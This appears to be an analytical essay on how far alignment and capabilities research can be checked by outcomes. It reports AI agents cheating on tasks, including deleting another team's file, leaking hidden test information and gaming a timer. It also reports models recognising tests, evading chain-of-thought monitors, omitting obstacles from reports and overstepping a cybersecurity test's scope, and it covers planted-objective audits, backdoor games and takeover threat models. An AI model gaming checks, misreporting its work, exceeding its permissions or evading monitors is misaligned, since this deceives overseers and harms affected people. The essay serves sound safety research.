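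Companies also differ widely in how often their agents cheat. In December the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests agents on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. One agent had to free up space in a shared folder and deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. How a developer trains a model evidently has a large effect on how often it cheats.

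A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if researchers detect most cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

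Undetected cheating also distorts measures of capability. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

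Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Counting those 15 as passes gives a score of 60%, counting them as failures gives 45%, and leaving them out gives 45 out of 85, or 53%. Researchers who count cheating as failure but notice only ten of the 15 cases would report 50%, so the score depends on what people notice even when a program runs every test.

A model can also exploit a test without breaking an obvious rule. In a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program to meet a target that peralice had made harder to reach. The test timed only one function, and the model moved an unusual amount of work outside that function and tailored its code to the test cases. The timer worked correctly, but the criterion had a gap that a weaker programmer might never have found.

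### Models that recognize tests

A model can affect the result of an alignment test without altering the testing software. If it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it can behave better than it otherwise would. As the earlier calculation showed, the more often dishonest models recognize a test, the weaker a pass is as evidence of honesty.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The newer model performed similarly on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also left known obstacles out of its reports more often, which a busy reader could easily miss.

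Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores are a sign of losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, and the situations people use the models in get harder. This is plausible, but a count of how often a model recognizes tests doesn't show how much its behavior changes when it does.

Anthropic's measurements leave a similar gap. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations reached that score, up from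 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, the system card gives little information about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit would greatly overstate the model's safety if awareness turned a harmful action into a harmless one in most of those conversations, but it might be about right if awareness mostly made the model comment on how artificial the scenario was.

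An experiment by peralice measured the effect on behavior directly, in one environment where models often cheated. It compared the same prompt with and without an added first line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Adding the line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, from 57% of attempts to 53%, but cut Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%.

In this environment, if Fable 5.2 could easily tell it was being tested, a researcher would find about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without the warning. The two models would also look further apart than they are, because the warning widens the gap between them from 23 percentage points to 46. However, peralice called the work very tentative, and a model told outright that it is in a test may react differently from one that works this out for itself.

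How often models mention being tested can be a misleading measure of how often they recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized as many but mentioned it less often.

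Apollo had already encountered this problem in 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as one limitation of its safety argument that awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI added a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra six days after publishing its results. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

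Evaluation awareness affects some outcome checks more than others. A valid proof is valid whether or not the model knew that a kernel would check it. A model that recognizes a test of its mathematical ability could deliberately do badly, but it couldn't solve problems beyond its ability. Awareness most undermines tests of how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

### Judges with AI help

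The first premise does not establish what a judge can notice, and other AI systems can help judges notice more. For example, the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became much more accurate after examining evidence from AI agents.

Debate can also help people who know much less than the systems they are judging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. When weaker models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

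Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The fourth premise would suggest the opposite. The judges probably improved because each debater faced an opponent who gained by exposing its mistakes. Approval may be a safer training target when an opponent is competing for it by pointing out faults. But the debaters could quote a passage that contained the right answer, which isn't possible for many questions about alignment.

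How far this help extends depends on how much stronger the other system is. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modeled oversight with four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. In one, the overseer looks for a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the stronger system has put into some code. The researchers estimated how performance in each game depends on general ability, measured by Elo ratings. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

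With a total gap of 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps. These rates are calculated from fitted curves, and real oversight could use tools that the games left out. But they suggest that checking a stronger system through a series of small steps can fail more often than it succeeds.

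Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods will work for the hardest questions in alignment research. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier ones may still need difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on a model trained to misbehave reveals about a different model. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

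An AI helper can also have poor judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's description of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when teams used Mythos 5.2 for biology research. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it cited papers with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A reviewer could use such a model to check whether a citation exists, but would have less reason to trust its opinion of whether the paper matters.

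In the example of the 1,000 papers, suppose that with AI help the judge accepts 30% of the unsound papers instead of 60%. The judge then accepts 450 sound papers and 150 unsound ones, so 75% of the accepted papers are sound. That is up from 60% without the help, but still below the 90% the judge achieved before the authors got stronger.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how much AI help improves judges' verdicts by using questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Researchers would give non-experts AI help and compare their verdicts with the experts'. They also suggest having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Neither experiment can include errors that no expert could recognize, but both could show how quickly help stops working as the gap between AI and its judges grows.

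### Where a check depends on someone noticing

The second premise is true of the verdict, but the verdict is only part of a check. With the car-seller benchmark, someone still had to notice whether the criterion left out a kind of lie, whether the model could read the answer key, and whether it recognized that it was being tested. These problems become harder to notice as systems improve, just as mistakes in a paper do.

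The word "only" is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that a check weakens in the parts that depend on someone noticing a fault, including the choice of criterion. Those parts include the verdict on every paper in expert review, while in an outcome check they are mostly the design of the test and the inference from its result.

Outcome checks keep a practical advantage, since a team can fix a gap in a benchmark once and rerun it, while reviewers have to look for new faults in every paper. The advantage shrinks if AI agents also design the checks. People now choose most alignment metrics and agents try to improve the scores, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing metrics too. A flaw in such a metric might be harder to spot than a flaw in a human-written one, and it would affect all the research that used the metric.

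Mathematics could face a mild form of the same problem if a much stronger system invents the definitions and decides which theorems about them are worth proving. A proof checker's kernel, if sound, will check every step as reliably as before. But mathematicians will still have to notice if a definition doesn't mean what they thought it did.

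## Which capabilities and alignment claims can be settled by outcomes

How much a field relies on people to notice faults depends on the claims its researchers make. The first six claims in the table below come from capabilities research and the last six from alignment research.

| Claim | Criterion | What returns the verdict | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new model is better at coding" | It solves at least 5% more of a benchmark's problems | The benchmark's tests | Whether the problems resemble real programming |
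| "This optimizer makes training 1.3 times as fast" | It reaches the same loss with 1/1.3 of the computing power | The measured loss | Whether the researchers tuned both optimizers equally well |
| "Program A plays better than program B" | A scores over 51.4% in 4,900 games | The rules of the game | Whether A would also beat other opponents |
| "The new model is profitable" | A year's revenue from it exceeds its costs | The company's accounts | Which shared costs to include |
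| "This idea will scale" | It still beats the usual method with 100 times the computing power | Experts, until someone pays for the large run | How well small runs predict large ones |
| "This model reasons generally" | None that experts agree on | Experts | What general reasoning is |
| "Training made the model less sycophantic" | It endorses fewer false beliefs on a held-out benchmark | A fixed scoring rule or a model grader | Whether the benchmark resembles conversations with real users |
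| "The auditors found the planted objective" | Their description matches what the researchers planted | A comparison with the researchers' records | Whether objectives that nobody planted are as easy to find |
| "This internal feature causes the false answer" | Suppressing the feature changes the answer as predicted | The model's output | What the feature represents |
| "A strong model can learn well from a weak one" | The training method recovers at least 80% of the performance gap | The answer key of a held-out test | Whether people supervising a superhuman system are in a similar position |
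| "AI systems may hide their goals until they have power" | None that experts agree on | Experts | How plausible each step is |
| "This model is safe to release" | The estimated risk is below a stated limit | Reviewers of the safety case | Whether the evidence is complete and how to combine it |

Four capabilities claims and four alignment claims can be checked by outcomes. The numbers are equal because of which examples were chosen, but the examples show that both fields have some claims that can be checked by outcomes and others that need judgment.

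A large training run can test whether an idea scales, but no test, however well funded, can settle whether a model reasons generally until people agree on what general reasoning is. If a model passed every existing reasoning benchmark, a critic could reply that it had practiced on similar problems, and a defender could reply that people also reason best about familiar things.

The claim about AI systems hiding their goals is a threat model, an account of how a system could cause serious harm. Experiments can test parts of it, such as whether current models behave better when they think people are watching. Experts still have to judge whether a future system would go through all the steps in the threat model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It depends on similar judgments, because the people writing it have to decide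 which threat models to address.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a precise measurement, such as a model's error in predicting internet text, has improved. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the data and what to test next. These questions take judgment, but further experiments can expose a wrong answer. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this second group, because people have been fairly good at checking proofs even without software. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and much writing about the distant future, people have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they can only think about arguments and debate them.

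This classification depends on which checks are available, not on how original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast for 2050 has a right answer, but nobody can look it up when deciding whether to believe the forecast. Research can also change category. Early discussions of AI systems that only pretend to be aligned were conceptual, but researchers can now test some of those ideas on real models.

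Capabilities research includes a lot of "number-go-up" work, which tries to improve a measurable score, while much of alignment research is normal science. Some alignment work also tries to improve scores, such as Chen and colleagues' attempts to improve sycophancy scores. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists and physicists, because they can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behavior and can run experiments at the speed of a computer. Their experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

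He is much less confident about conceptual research, where experts often go on disagreeing. In alignment, that includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases.

### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

An audit of a model's alignment normally has no answer key. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless or they may have missed the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) created an answer key by planting a problem. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

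Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can play the game twice, because they would already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, so the team ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The team had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

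Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

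With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the target models were trained, with the average across all the tools ranging from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers hid the behavior.

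Some behaviors were hard to find because they appeared only in particular situations. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents that only chatted with the model rarely noticed this. Other agents had a tool that made the model write messages as a user, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These agents tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model.

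These tests contain hidden judgments even though they have an answer key. A language model decided whether any of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behavior, and allowing ten guesses made success easier. The original model also already had some bad behaviors, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail the test.

Tests with known answers can also reveal false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit could identify models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they included only two harmless models. An audit that wrongly flagged a quarter of all harmless models would still have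 a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) of clearing both.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior may leave traces, while a real problem might be spread more widely through the model.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. They can test an explanation by changing that activity and seeing what happens. Carlsmith gives the example of Lindsay and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that worked backward to a false answer but wrote out reasoning that didn't reflect this. They identified the internal features that seemed responsible, then altered them to check that they played the predicted role.

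Researchers can still misunderstand what they changed. One of the *AuditBench* tools was meant to make models more honest. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the average difference in internal activity between honest and dishonest responses, then added it to the activity of the model under investigation. This changed the models' answers, but they often confessed to bad behavior they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% because it followed these false leads. The experiment supports the claim that this pattern of activity affects what a model admits to, but gives much less support to the claim that the pattern represents honesty.

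### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The performance gap recovered, which Anthropic used to score its AI agents' training methods, is also an outcome measure for an alignment problem. It measures how much of the benefit of training on correct labels a strong model gets when it is trained on a weak model's labels instead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, wanted an "outcome-gradable" problem and say that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

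The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97%. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

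The 97% probably overstates how well the method works in general. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that suited that test. The researchers then applied the best method to mathematics and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Anthropic reports that the method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

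The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding problems, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. This was cheating because the researchers wanted methods that would also work when nobody can run a test. The scoring software couldn't distinguish cheating from legitimate results, so people had to decide which scores counted.

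The scores also depend on an earlier judgment, because the answer key for the chat task records opinions about which reply was better. A method that scores well may therefore have learned to reproduce the biases of whoever gave those opinions.

Anthropic's summary describes the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies a method that had recovered 78% of the gap, not the one that recovered 97%. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that they used too crude a way of extracting the larger model's preferences. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the best method.

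Even a method that worked at every model size might not work with a person as the supervisor instead of a weak model. People make different mistakes from weak models, and a superhuman system might exploit those mistakes in ways that a 4-billion-parameter student can't.

### Using experiments to improve conceptual work

Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research can help people automate conceptual alignment research. If AI systems could do the empirical work as well as the best human researchers, people could use them to run a huge number of experiments on ways of evaluating research.

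Some outcome tests would resemble the tests of AI-assisted non-experts that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce them with the model's help. For philosophy, researchers could put subtle mistakes into arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help. For predictions about society, they could build a small simulated civilization, ask for forecasts, then run the simulation to see which were right.

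Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because the right answers are harder to obtain. A method that works on string theory may not work on threat models. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for training. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may become very good at predicting misleading results. And if people can't tell a good new test from a bad one, they can't check whether the training worked.

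The experiments would still be useful for ruling out methods. If AI help doesn't enable people to find planted mistakes in a philosophical argument, there is little reason to trust it with a safety case. If it does, people still have to judge how similar the two tasks are.

### Whether alignment is unusually fuzzy

Bowkis et al. and Anthropic both say that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Bowkis et al. add that even alignment tasks that seem crisp involve many small decisions. A researcher who automates the search for dangerous behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to construct each scenario and how to interpret what the model does. These choices affect larger judgments, such as whether the search was thorough.

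*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that only the field's final goal, building superintelligence safely, is unusually hard to check. People can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct as easily as they can in other fields. They can also tell whether a technique works under a given threat model's assumptions. AI control research, for instance, looks for ways to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. It has clearly started a new subfield, and people can recognize that without knowing whether it will prevent a catastrophe.

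The essay also argues that capabilities research is less objective than it looks, because it matters "which line went up". A team can accidentally train on the test questions or choose a benchmark that makes its method look good. Researchers need good judgment to choose a metric worth improving.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. A test suite would have missed these main faults because the code worked. The study covered only two papers, the reviewers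 knew that AI had written the submissions, and newer models may do better.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) compares how models perform on software and research tasks when the instructions leave out some requirements. Leading models kept 56% to 81% of the score they got with full instructions on the software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. A missed software requirement often causes an error when the program runs, while an experiment that lacks a necessary control will usually run without error. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise describes carrying out research as checkable, and gives choosing a research direction as the standard example of a task that isn't.

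The reply seems right about most individual papers. It is less convincing about whole fields, because the value of an alignment result depends heavily on the final goal. A technique may work perfectly under a threat model that turns out to be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also optimize the wrong metric, but they usually find out when a model disappoints its users, and can then try again. In alignment, finding out by failing may be too dangerous. Starting a new subfield doesn't prove that the work is valuable either, since it mainly shows that other researchers found the idea interesting. The essay itself warns that research communities can lead each other into useless questions.

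### Where the shares differ

Nobody seems to have counted how many claims in each field have outcome checks. As a rough substitute, the post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores the quality of feedback in ten research areas from 1 to 10, averaging its author's own ratings with some from AI models. The five capabilities areas averaged 7.5 and the five safety areas 3.4. The highest score in safety was 4.4, for AI control, and the lowest in capabilities was 6.0, for producing training data. Alignment theory got 1.4 and training efficiency 9.1.

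These ratings are opinions from a project that took only about a week, but they fit the examples in the table. In capabilities research, the measured result is often close to what people want, since a cheaper training run is valuable in itself. Alignment researchers study a planted objective or a 4-billion-parameter student mainly to learn about other systems, so even their most objective results usually require a further judgment about how well the findings apply to those systems.

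Outcomes can therefore settle some claims in both fields, while others need judgment, but capabilities research has a larger share of claims that outcomes can settle. Capabilities researchers use judgment mostly to decide which ideas to pursue and to assess whether they will scale and how broad a model's abilities are. Alignment also needs judgment for its most important decision, whether a model is safe to release.

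Capabilities research may lose some of its advantage. A commenter on the same post pointed out that once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, the obvious way to measure further progress is to give them longer tasks, which will take much longer to produce results. Researchers would then have to judge how far to trust a quicker proxy.

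## Safety claims whose decisive test would be a catastrophe

Researchers use a quicker proxy when the real test would be too slow or expensive, but for some alignment claims, such as the claim that a superhuman system will not seize control from the people running it, nobody should run the real test. A takeover would prove the claim false without an expert to confirm it, but by then the answer would be useless. Good behavior would never quite prove the claim true, since a system that has behaved well for a year might be waiting for a better opportunity.

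### Direct feedback and safe feedback

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

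Griffin thinks capabilities researchers can often get feedback that is reasonably direct and safe. A developer who wants an AI system to make money could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual portfolio, then a real portfolio, and then a whole company by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the risk may rise gradually. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document about company culture, has some effect on profit, which people can measure. Griffin accepts that automating capabilities research could still be dangerous, because the resulting system could be misaligned, but says the feedback itself isn't the source of the danger.

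In alignment, the most direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. At the other, safe extreme, developers could reward research that looks good to human reviewers, but this may teach a system to produce convincing mistakes. For Griffin, the key question is whether alignment has useful tasks between these extremes. That depends on how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on current ones, and on whether capabilities advance smoothly or in jumps. If alignment continues to lack useful feedback from such tasks while AI systems improve themselves, automated alignment research could fail even if the problem has a solution, because the solution has to arrive before the systems that require it.

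### How much a clean record shows

Developers might hope to avoid the dangerous experiment by running many harmless trials. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

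If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is approximately 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is one per billion flight hours. Applying the same formula to hours of operation gives the testing time needed:

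| Upper bound on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that models extrapolating from the drop in failures as programmers fix bugs also need too much testing. They also found that engineers weren't justified in assuming that two separately written programs, run side by side, fail independently. If the programs did fail independently, and each failed on one input in 30,000, they would fail together on only about one input in a billion.

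A clean record also predicts less than people might expect. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is. If such a person treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, then after n clean trials the probability that the next m will also be clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the next 1,000 have only about a 50% chance of all being clean. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 99,000 clean trials. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore describes the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be useful, and in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably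 not in every case.

In a 1972 essay, the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions like these "trans-scientific", meaning that people can state them in the language of science but can't use science to answer them. One example was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, which would take about eight billion mice to establish. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say which questions they couldn't answer with science.

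### Why millions of trials may not help

AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft engineers or mouse breeders. They can afford three million conversations with a model, but the formula gives a bound of one in a million only if those conversations resemble the situations the claim is about.

Suppose one conversation in ten million gives a model a real chance to seize control, and the model takes every such chance. A test of three million ordinary conversations has a 74% probability of including no such chance, so the model would probably pass. If it then handled a billion conversations, it would get about 100 chances. Researchers could test it on artificial opportunities instead, but it might recognize them as tests, and giving it a real opportunity would risk the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

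The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If monitoring never catches a particular kind of failure, running more trials doesn't help bound the rate of that kind.

The conversations all come from one model, so they aren't independent evidence about future models. If each new model counts as a single trial, 20 models without a catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 14% on the chance of catastrophe per model. Even that bound assumes the next model is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, but developers are deliberately making it more capable.

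Testing a weaker model that can't seize control doesn't show whether it would if it could. Bowkis and colleagues add that the range of harmful strategies grows with capability. For example, an advanced model might deliberately behave in ways that steer its own training. If weaker models can't do this, testing them won't show how often a stronger one would try. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its August 2026 risk report: a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

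### How METR judged a real safety claim

In that risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July 2026 models was low. The argument has eight main claims, and the report states most of its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior generally.

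Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, the particular training these models received, and its assessment of their alignment. On their own, two of these reasons support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. If each reason halves the probability of misalignment and they are independent, together they cut it to about a sixteenth. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would show some sign of it, the reduction might be closer to half. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging this overlap can make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct.

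In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

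In its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, given that the model might recognize when it was being tested.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

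Of the reasons to believe a model won't cause a catastrophe, limited capability is probably the easiest to check by outcomes. Researchers can give the model the tasks it would need to do to cause one and see whether it fails, although they have to assume it isn't failing on purpose. But this reason will stop holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. That is a different threat, but a model that can do AI research on its own may also have some of the abilities needed to evade control.

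METR saw extensive non-public data for its November work on automated research, but judgment was still needed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

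Later events do little to confirm an opinion like METR's. Suppose one expert put the risk of a catastrophe from the July models at 1% and another put it at 10%. The first expert therefore gave a 99% chance of no catastrophe and the second gave 90%, a ratio of only 1.1. If no catastrophe happens, someone who had thought the two experts equally likely to be right would favor the first by 52% to 48%.

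Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet "verify" companies' safety claims in the usual sense. Cotra, who works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views. Publishing it would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, though their conclusions would still be judgments.

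### Moving in small steps

If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may never have to make one large, untested leap. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan, in which people and the current AI agents study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after that. The hope is that the current agents can always do the extra research each small step requires.

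A commenter on Griffin's note was encouraged that AI progress so far has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. Smaller gaps make evidence from one model more relevant to the next. They also give developers real outcomes to learn from, since a reckless system might try something harmful long before it could succeed.

A patient system might not give that warning. Suppose a system's chance of seizing control rises from 1% to 10% to 50% over three generations, and it will try only when the chance reaches 50%. Its behavior will change abruptly even though its capabilities grew smoothly, and the good behavior of the first two generations will have been misleading.

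Smaller steps also mean more assessments, any of which could be wrong. If each of 20 assessments has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, there is about an 18% chance of at least one such mistake. Splitting each step in two gives 40 assessments, and if the chance of a mistake in each falls to 0.5%, the total is still about 18%. Splitting the steps therefore helps only if it more than halves the chance of a mistake in each assessment. That might happen if errors come mostly from large jumps in ability, but not if the assessors repeat the same mistaken assumption every time.

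This approach produces outcomes only for models that developers have already deployed. Deciding whether to deploy the next model still requires judgment, though that judgment is better informed than if developers had skipped several generations.

### Near-misses and deliberate flaws

Near-misses provide outcomes without a catastrophe. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

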